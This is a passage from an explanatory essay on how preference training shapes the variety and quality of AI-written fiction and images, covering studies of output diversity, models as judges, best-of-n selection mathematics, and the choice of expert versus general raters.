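Different companies' models also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. It compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

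A re-analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, makes these numbers look less dramatic. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as a reference point, and such responses have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs did so, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

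They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. That is repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

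Both papers study finished models, so neither can show whether preference training caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and models learning from each other's output as possible causes. They also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models tracked the average rating less well when responses were similar in quality or raters disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good metaphors higher, optimising for that score could eliminate the other. Part of this weaker correlation is to be expected, though, because correlations generally fall when the items differ less.

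### When the variety disappears

Researchers can get closer to the cause by testing a model after each stage of training. In an early example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023). RLHF gave better summaries than imitation alone, but repeated summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning.

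Kirk and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence that optimisation in particular reduces variety. In one comparison, they skipped reinforcement learning, took 16 summaries from the imitation-stage model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On two of three measures, the summaries they kept varied across posts about as much as the imitation model's own, or more. Summaries from reinforcement learning were slightly less varied. Both methods used the same reward model, so it can't fully explain the difference. They then raised β, which should have preserved variety by keeping the trained model closer to the reference. But variety fell further, so real training runs can evidently depart a long way from the ideal formula.

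Later studies found that much of the loss of variety occurs during imitation. For poems by the Tulu-3 family of models, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured variety at 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after preference training, so each stage roughly halved it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of Olmo 3 models through the same stages on 15 tasks. The line that imitated reasoning examples from only two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's variety during imitation and another 4 percentage points in preference training. The other line, which imitated a broader set of sources, lost 38% and then another 23 points. The two lines kept similar shares of the original variety, 34% and 38%.

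Preference training thus seems to remove more variety when imitation has preserved more of it. Human taste can't be the whole explanation, because some of the preference data for the second line came from a GPT model's judgements. The pattern is not universal. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' output is more varied than the human data it is supposed to match.

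*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how two researchers, Hamilton and Mimno, traced a recurring story pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data. A model can copy such a pattern from its examples even if no rater preferred it.

### The same models as writers and judges

If preference training taught a model to favor conventional writing, the model might also favor it when judging other people's stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the version of each model from every training stage write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

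They measured predictability by running each story through a base model from the other family and recording the probability it assigned to each next token. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9% less surprising than the base model's, and those by the trained Zephyr models were 24 to 25% less surprising. Almost all of the change came at the imitation stage, and preference training didn't add to it. But when scored by the family's own trained model, each family's stories did become even more predictable after preference training.

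Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories and the start of a sentence naming the better one, then measured the probabilities of A and B as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards one position. By their best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The statistical upper limit on the increase was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

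Changing "better" to "more creative" in the question made the trained judges fail in a different way. As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained model failed. Most of the trained models mainly answered A whichever order the texts were in, but Zephyr's imitation-stage model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The trained judges also gave more weight to length when the question was about creativity.

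This counts against the idea that raters pass on to the model a single taste for the conventional, which then governs everything it does. In these families, the models' writing became more predictable over training, but their judgement barely changed. However, the experiment covered only two small models and ten prompts. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages, so it is hard to tell whether a judge preferred predictable writing or the writing of a particular stage. The experiment also did not measure the human raters' taste, and they could favour typical text even if the models they trained do not.

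### Less varied or worse

A model's stories can improve while becoming more alike. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative-writing test, variety fell by 63% in both lines of models, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Other Olmo models, trained with reinforcement learning but without imitation or preference training first, kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons.

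Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss came from eliminating wrong answers by looking only at correct outputs. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers. On one set of programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there came from making fewer mistakes. Nobody can make the same calculation for stories without first deciding which ones are good.

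Predictability is no better as a measure of quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr by making its word choice more random, or by picking the more surprising of the stories it wrote without the added randomness. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. Several of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves.

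The studies therefore answer different questions:

| Study | What it measures about convention | How it measures quality | Compares models before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | obedience to requests for unconventional pictures | no separate measure of artistic quality | yes, for some models |
| Kirk and colleagues | variety of summaries | GPT-4's preferences | yes |
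| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | raters' liking for typical text; variety of writing | an AI judge's scores | yes, for Tulu-3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | similarity within and between models | human ratings | no |
| Karouzos and colleagues | variety across 15 tasks | correct answers, or an AI judge | yes |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | predictability of stories; judges' liking for it | the authors' blind reading of a few pairs | yes |

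None of these studies compares the best story a model can write before and after preference training. That comparison matters because average quality can rise while excellent, strange stories, already rare, become too unlikely for anyone to see.

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal much about sameness because each one shows a rater only two stories. Someone who reads one story about Elara's disappearance may reasonably prefer it to a rambling alternative. The repetition becomes a fault only for someone who reads many such stories, and developers don't usually collect preferences from that reader.

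## The reply that people can recognise work they could not produce

A reader who has never written a novel can still tell that one novel is better than another. Defenders of approval-based training reply that a model trained on raters' choices therefore isn't limited by how well the raters write, since they only have to notice when it has written something good, whereas a model trained to imitate the raters' own stories will struggle to write better than the best of them. Lambert says a core intuition for why preference data works so well is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The difference between how well someone can judge work and how well they can produce it is called the verification-generation gap.

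Meta made this argument in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an early family of open chatbots. Many of the team at first preferred to train on example answers, which carry more information than a choice between two. But the annotators' writing varied in quality, and a model that imitated it learned the bad answers along with the good. Its performance was also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". A model trained on comparisons could try kinds of writing that even the best annotators would not have attempted, and the annotators could still judge which of two attempts was better. The report compares them to people who can appreciate and criticise art without being accomplished artists.

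In Meta's report, the worst answers disappeared over successive versions of the model. That raises the average, but it doesn't show that the best answers surpassed what the best annotators could write. Meta also conjectures that RLHF is the main reason language models write so well.

### Summaries that beat the human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a small scale at OpenAI. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained two models of different sizes on them. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the human summaries, was preferred to them 43% of the time. The larger of the two models trained on comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for summary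 length. Since the model trained only to imitate did worse than the human summaries, training on comparisons seems to explain why the other two did better.

The human summaries were not a high standard, however. They were the "TL;DR" lines that people had added to their own posts, and raters gave them full marks only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger model's summaries. On news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The raters wrote no summaries of their own for comparison, so the experiment shows that a model surpassed the examples it started from, but not that it surpassed its raters.

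In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model trained on 100 pieces of written criticism produced summaries that matched human ones when the best of several attempts was chosen. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on comparisons across many tasks, beat the same human summaries only 35% of the time. Developers now routinely train models on comparisons, and researchers have moved from summaries to fiction and from human raters to models that judge their own work.

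### Why a mediocre judge can beat a good writer

The simplest way to turn judgement into better work is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and a judge keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose that the quality of the drafts for one prompt has a standard deviation of σ, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. If scores and quality are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line plus noise), the expected gain over a single draft is

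gain = ρ · σ · E[max of n standard normals]

The last factor is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula, which for the largest draw becomes

n · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the n draws could be the largest, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it.

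The factor ρ appears because the winning draft is partly good and partly lucky. If its score is 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, its quality is on average only 2.5ρ standard deviations above the average quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same effect for scores made up of quality plus independent noise. The share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores, which equals ρ². Noisy scores are also more spread out than quality, by a factor of 1/ρ, so the gain is again proportional to ρ.

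The next table shows the gain for several values of n. Its second column comes from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which lists the average distance between the highest and lowest of n draws. By symmetry, the largest draw is on average half that distance above the mean.

| Drafts (n) | Average largest draw | Gain with ρ = 0.3 | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect judge |
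|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17σ | 0.28σ | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35σ | 0.58σ | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46σ | 0.77σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75σ | 1.25σ | 2.51σ |

A judge with ρ = 0.5 is not very discerning. Under the same assumptions, this judge would pick the better of two random drafts 67% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.3 would do so 60% of the time (the general formula is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π). Li and colleagues' reward model for stories was about as accurate as the first judge, though it was predicting people's verdicts, not quality itself. Yet a draft 1.25σ above average is better than about 89% of single drafts, and one 0.75σ above average is better than about 77%.

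Suppose a skilled writer writes only one story, and that writer's average story is one σ better than the model's. A judge with ρ = 0.5, who may be unable to write at all, can match that story by choosing from fewer than 30 of the model's drafts. A judge with ρ = 0.3 would need about 1,500. Adding drafts brings diminishing returns, since going from 100 to 10,000 raises the last factor only from 2.5 to about 3.9, while doubling ρ doubles the gain.

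Training builds this selection into the model. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of τ, the formula for the best trained model implies that average quality rises by ρ · σ · τ/β. When β is two-fifths of τ, the gain is the same as from choosing the best of 100 drafts, but the model reaches that level on average with a single draft.

### What the formula takes for granted

Selection needs drafts that differ in quality. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that the gain from choosing between two drafts is the average difference in their quality multiplied by the judge's skill above chance. If two drafts differ by ten points on average, and a judge picks the better one 70% of the time whatever the difference, the gain is 10 × (0.7 − 0.5), or two points. A model that tells the story of Elara's disappearance every time gives the judge almost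 nothing to choose between. Training that makes stories more alike can therefore remove the differences that further training needs.

A real model might never write something superb, however many drafts it produces, although the bell curve implies that it eventually will. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models' continuations of stories were markedly less uncertain than those of professional writers, when the same model was used to write and to measure uncertainty. Uncertain writing isn't necessarily good, but if a model produces the best ending to a story only once in a million drafts, a judge who reads 100 drafts has about one chance in 10,000 of seeing it.

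The correlation used in the formula must also be the one among drafts for the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Much of this came from agreement about which prompts had good answers, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. According to the formula, such a judge should capture about 27% of the gain from perfect selection. GPT-5 captured 21%, partly because it often gave several answers the same score.

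When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, ties became rare and it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. Some of these pairs were easy, which raised the figure. GPT-5 was 94% accurate when the answers differed greatly in quality, but only 66% accurate when they were close. So a judge that reliably rejects bad stories may be much less help in choosing among good ones.

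Stiennon and colleagues had found a more extreme case with ROUGE, an automatic score based on how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated people, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on comparisons. Their reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time on these better summaries. Because the formula holds ρ constant however good the drafts become, it predicts that more selection always helps, but Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell.

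### Stories, proofs and code

Much of the confidence that checking work is easier than producing it comes from mathematics and programming, where finding an answer may take a long search but a computer can check it. Someone who cannot find an integral, for example, can still check a proposed answer by differentiating it, which is a routine procedure. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, which solved 42% of the problems from a university integration contest, to judge a model that solved 50%. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, that model solved 67%.

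No routine procedure can check whether a short story is good. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore treats the aesthetic gap as distinct from the gaps for facts and for computation, and notes that aesthetic work is hard to measure objectively.

In their own experiments, they taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When they changed a fact, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. Recognition can therefore be easier than production partly because it is less exacting. A researcher can catch a judge that accepts too many factual answers by checking them against the correct ones, but there is no answer key for stories.

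Motwani and colleagues argue that the gap between recognising quality and producing it should be wider in creative work, because a writer must search for something both good and new. But novelty also makes work harder to judge. A rater who has read little fiction may mistake a worn-out plot for an original one, so judging novelty requires wide reading, even if it doesn't require a talent for writing.

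Judging long works also takes a lot of time. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read, so a person would need 600 hours to choose the best of 100. Raters could read only the opening chapters, but then their choices would be a less reliable guide to the quality of the whole book, and ρ would probably fall. Writing a good novel takes far longer than reading one, but the difference is much smaller than in mathematics, where a computer may check in seconds a proof that took years to find.

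First impressions can also mislead raters. Lambert warns of "prefix bias", where the beginning of an answer influences the rater's choice too much. In the lighthouse example, four raters preferred Story A only because they missed a detail that a second reading would reveal. Raters can misjudge even very short texts. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, while the researchers thought many of those summaries poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The raters had partly learned how to recognise a good summary, even though the summaries had fewer than 50 words.

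Raters might have learned to judge summaries better by writing some themselves. Kant's young poet corrected his opinion of his own poem after practice had sharpened his judgement. Someone who has tried and failed to end a story without killing the main character may notice when another writer does it well, which other readers may miss. If people form taste partly by making things, raters who cannot write will tend to have a lower ρ than those who can. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, since a judge with ρ = 0.3 still gains something from selection, and many good editors acquired their taste mainly by reading.

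### Models that judge their own stories

Motwani and colleagues measured the gap between recognising good short fiction and producing it. They had small open models from the Qwen3 family write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and keep the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with single drafts. It picked the chosen ones more than half the time, even when the model had written only two stories. The advantage grew with more drafts and was greater for the model with 8 billion parameters than for the one with 4 billion.

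The same model was writer and judge here, so the result is fairly direct evidence of a gap between writing and judging in a matter of taste. However, the test used GPT-5.2's opinion as its measure of quality. If a Qwen model liked the same clichés as GPT-5.2, it could appear to have good judgement just by choosing them.

The next experiment partly answers this worry. Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model using a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy compared stories on 13 criteria, which the researchers introduced one at a time, starting with whether the story followed the prompt and ending with originality. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's work to the original's 70.5% of the time. The model had improved by human standards without training on human choices between stories, although the researchers had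 supplied the criteria.

The form of judgement also mattered. When the frozen copy scored each story separately against the full list of criteria, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 57.5% of the time. When the frozen copy compared stories in pairs using the same list, the figure was 69.6%. Comparisons added much less on health questions, where the criteria were easier to check. This fits the idea that a judge can often rank stories without being able to measure how good each one is.

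These gains started from a low base. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 98% of its comparisons with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 before training, and still lost 72% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 59% of the time, but gave them slightly lower marks when scoring against a list of criteria. A model that writes poorly can evidently judge writing well enough to improve its own. A model that already writes excellently would be a harder test, because its drafts would be closer in quality.

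*LitBench* (2025) trained small reward models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, on people's choices between stories. They predicted such choices better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge in the comparison without this training, and a separate human evaluation confirmed that a model of this kind could pick out better stories. Reward models were less accurate when asked to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, even when they had learned to reason from a much stronger model. Working through the steps generally helps in checking a proof, so judging a story may be a different kind of task.

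### Better than the raters could write

The reply shows that a model can exceed its raters in production, one of the four senses of "exceed". The model can write better stories than its raters could, provided that it sometimes produces good drafts and the raters can tell them from the others more often than chance. The raters' skill at writing can matter only indirectly, through its effect on their judgement.

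The reply doesn't show that a model can judge more reliably than any one of its raters, because the formula takes the judge's accuracy as given. It also offers only limited help with work that raters would endorse after study. If their hurried choices correlate at 0.3 with the opinions they would reach on reflection, selection will usually move the model towards work they would still admire later, but only through qualities they can see on a first reading. Their choices don't reward the missing boat in Story B, and if ρ is zero for some quality, choosing from a million drafts won't improve it.

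The reply also does not remove the pressure towards safe work, because it addresses only how well the model's work can meet the judge's standard. The argument about pooling is about what that standard is.

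## The reply that better-chosen raters would raise the standard

A developer who dislikes what its raters reward can look for better raters. Doubling a panel's discernment would double the gain from choosing among drafts. Some people would hire experts, while others would hire a small team committed to one style or listen only to the person who will read the story.

A model trained on the choices of five celebrated novelists may write better than the public would have asked for, but it would then have exceeded the public's taste, not the novelists'.

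### Hume's true judges

The classic case for experts is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume grants that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the book, but he denies that this makes all tastes equally good. He thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicate perception, long practice, experience in comparing works, and no prejudice. He thinks such people are rare.

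He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. A vote would have gone against the kinsmen, and asking more drinkers would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

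Critics have long accused Hume of circular reasoning, because on his account good books are the ones that true judges admire, yet we seem to recognise true judges by their admiration for good books. A company hiring raters has the same problem. It can test applicants, but somebody has to decide the right answers. HPSv3 used the answers of twenty artists, and so selected annotators who agreed with those artists.

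The company can escape part of the circle, because it can check most of Hume's marks without deciding which story is better. It can ask applicants whether any boat called at the lighthouse that winter. It can show them the same pair twice to see if they choose the same story, hide the authors' names, and ask how much they have read. Someone who does well on these tests notices more than other readers. But she may not prefer better stories, since two readers could both notice the missing boat and disagree about whether it improves Story B.

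In Hume's story, the key settled the argument about the wine, but no such physical evidence can settle an argument about books. The closest thing Hume offers is lasting admiration, such as that for Homer, who was admired in ancient Athens and still admired in the Paris and London of Hume's day. That evidence takes generations to accumulate, and experts can be wrong in the meantime. Hume thought Addison was as obviously superior to Bunyan as Milton was to Ogilby, but later readers have mostly ranked Bunyan above Addison.

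### Readers trained in writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether trained readers and ordinary readers reward the same prose. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were all asked to write up to 450 words in the manner of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

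The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by AI. No writer judged their own work. Without knowing which excerpt was which, each person chose the better-written one and the one closer to the author's style. The design comes close to Hume's conditions, since the writers had practice and experience in comparison, and the blind reading removed one obvious prejudice.

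The published odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, for example, those odds are 1.38 and 0.72, and the ratio is about 1.9. The table converts the ratios back into percentages.

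| Readers | AI method | Odds ratio, style | AI chosen, style | Odds ratio, quality | AI chosen, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | prompting | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| General | prompting | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| MFA | fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | fine-tuning | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models worked only from a prompt, the two groups were about 30 points apart on quality. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the general readers put the AI prose 0.3 ahead of the human prose, and the MFA readers put it 1.0 behind. A reward model trained on the general readers' votes would therefore push a language model further toward its usual style, while one trained on the MFA readers' votes would push it away. So the choice of raters matters a great deal, whichever group one thinks is right.

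The MFA readers also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 for agreement compared with 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pooling ratings does less damage when raters agree. But every pair compared a person's writing with a model's, so the MFA readers may have agreed mainly about the tics of AI prose, and they might agree much less about two good novels.

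*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. This paper also has 28 writers and 50 authors, probably the same ones, so it is not independent confirmation, but it does add the readers' reasons. The 131 lay judges wrote mostly about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one excerpt was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. Like Sancho's kinsmen, they could name particular ingredients, although writing programmes also teach people to talk like this.

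Fine-tuning on an author's books won the experts over, and that is imitation rather than approval-based training. The model learns to predict the author's next word, and no rater chooses anything. This changes what the model is likely to write before anyone compares drafts, so an expert panel choosing among GPT-4o's ordinary drafts might have found very few that it liked. The fine-tuning was also cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost at $81 per author, including generating the text, and found no clear advantage from training on a larger body of work. With both groups of readers counted together, the fine-tuned model won more than half of its comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

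The gap between MFA and general readers on quality also shrank, from about 30 points to 12, most likely because fine-tuning removed habits that only the experts had minded. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers were less likely to prefer prompted excerpts that the program flagged more confidently. Clichés explained only about 16% of that link, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

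The judges had written the excerpts the model competed against, so this is a fairly direct case of a model writing better than its judges. But the writers were imitating someone else's style, and 450 words are too few to test a plot. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better from a prompt alone. Li and colleagues trained a model on their screenwriters' votes, but neither of these papers did the same with its experts' votes, so neither measures how far expert approval alone could have taken a model.

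Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after revealing which excerpts the model had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of for the text. If a company hired them again, their votes might depend on whether it told them who had written each excerpt.

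### Ordinary readers and whole stories

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a study of 1,682 adults in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with a label that sometimes named the wrong kind of author. The ChatGPT stories scored higher for quality and engagement. Stories by either kind of author scored higher when they were labeled as human-written.

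In a follow-up, participants saw one story of each kind on the same theme and could not reliably tell which was which. Digital Trends reports that people who described themselves as more familiar with AI systems did better, so spotting AI writing may be a skill that people learn.

*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reported a similar result on a much smaller scale. Twenty people read two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without knowing who wrote them, and on average rated the AI stories slightly higher. As recently as 2024, Haoran Chu, co-author of a study described in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), said that AI was weaker than people at writing engaging stories.

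These results could count as a success for approval-based training, since developers trained ChatGPT to please people much like these participants, and it now pleases them more than some human authors do. Weisberg suggests a less flattering explanation. AI stories are clearer and easier to process, and they usually state their themes outright, while human stories leave readers to infer them. If so, the ratings reward ease on a first reading, as the votes for Story A did. The comparison also used only three human stories, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

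Professional judges may feel the same pull. According to Digital Trends, readers alleged that three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. A detection tool supported the allegations, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the allegations are right, a panel chosen for its taste picked work written by a model, and it is hard to tell whether that happened because the judges judged poorly or because the model wrote well.

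### One deliberate aesthetic

Experts with excellent taste can still disagree, as the five novelists did, so some developers pick one taste and train for it. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, did this in 2025 with FLUX.1 Krea. Breunig (2025) quotes the company's reasoning in *the rise of opinionated models*. Krea thinks large, varied data help with anatomy or rendering text, where there is a right answer, but it calls mixing different aesthetic tastes "almost adversarial". It gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. It would be easy to train a model that one of them loves by using only that person's labels, but a model trained on both sets of labels wouldn't follow either taste closely enough to satisfy them.

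Shirali and colleagues' case of long and short summaries has the same structure, so the claim has some mathematical support. But that support applies only when the prompt leaves the style open. Someone who asks for a minimalist drawing has already told the model what she likes, so raters who judge pictures against that request have less to disagree about.

Krea started with a base model from Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux. It first fine-tuned this model on fewer than a million pictures that matched the look it wanted, including some from its own earlier model, according to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*. It then collected preferences from labellers who understood the look. Krea had found that public preference data encouraged symmetry, soft textures and bland composition, according to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights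 for FLUX.1 Krea*. It had also found that LAION Aesthetics, a scoring model developers often use to pick training images, was biased towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds and bright images.

When all the labellers are aiming at one look, a 60–40 split probably means they are unsure which picture comes closer to it, not that their tastes differ. This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Training that turns the 60% into 98% then reduces variety, which Krea was willing to give up, but it doesn't override anyone's taste.

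The evidence that this works comes mostly from the companies involved. The announcement Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* claims that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched one of the company's own closed models, but it gives no figures. The claim is also slightly awkward for Krea's argument, because it means an opinionated model did well with general raters. Perhaps they had always liked the look, but earlier datasets seldom included it.

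In an informal test, Breunig turned three photographs into written descriptions and gave them to FLUX.1 Krea and an OpenAI model. He preferred Krea's pictures, though he thought OpenAI's picture of a cat was "unquestionably more correct". The best outside evidence is still Guo and colleagues' finding that Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures better than three other Flux models did, but that result could have other causes.

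Krea's next model moved away from a single look. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues say the model should cover many styles and let users steer among them, and they complain that other image models have converged on a few default aesthetics. They used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor training images, not to favour high-scoring ones, because a filter may give a low score to blur that an artist intended. Users can also upload reference images to show the style they want.

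The team still relied on its own taste for the final round of preference data, which came entirely from in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks. It then trained a general aesthetic reward model on data from the preference stage. The company had used its taste to set the look of FLUX.1 Krea, but in Krea 2 it meant to use that taste to improve pictures without choosing their style.

This proved difficult in one component, a language model that expands a short request into a detailed description for the image model. Lee and colleagues found that training it on the quality of the resulting pictures could make it settle into "a single safe, high-reward house style". They added a reward for variety among the pictures made from one prompt. When they phased this reward out during training, the pictures quickly became less varied, so they kept it on throughout. Even a company that wants variety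 and picks its own raters evidently has to reward variety separately.

Lee and colleagues cite Krea 2's top-ten place on a public leaderboard as evidence of its quality. They don't compare in-house labels with public ones while holding the rest of the training fixed, so it is hard to tell how much their choice of raters contributed.

### One reader at a time

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that choosing better raters would not solve the problem. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern had complained that almost no benchmark measures creativity. In a LessWrong discussion, *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, a reader suggested training models on the judgements of professional editors and literary talent scouts. Gwern replied that this would still optimise for the lowest common denominator, and that "changing the denominator population doesn't change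 that". He compares optimising for any panel of several people to declaring the Big Mac the objectively ideal food, and would accept only the current user as judge.

Gwern also says he asked the developer of a major new image generator how much of its expensive rating data reflected individual raters' preferences. The developer had no idea, and neither did a senior person at a language-model company whom Gwern asked the next night. He suspects that many dataset builders discard the record of who gave which rating.

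Gwern's reply overstates the case. The MFA readers and the general readers disagreed about which prose was better written, so changing the raters can change the standard a lot. The reader he was answering had also said that people broadly agree about what is dreadful and differ over finer points. But Gwern is right that a panel's average can be far from what any one reader wants, especially for the best prose. How far depends on how much the readers' tastes overlap.

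Suppose readers' liking for a set of drafts follows a bell curve, and a share s of the variation is common to all readers while the rest is personal. A reward model that captured the common part perfectly would correlate at √s with any one reader's liking. Gwern has in mind work that only one draft in 10,000 can match. The best of 10,000 drafts by the common taste is about 3.85 standard deviations above average on that scale, but it averages only 3.85 × √s on one reader's own scale. The last column of the table shows how many drafts that reader would need to choose from to find a favourite they like as much as that one.

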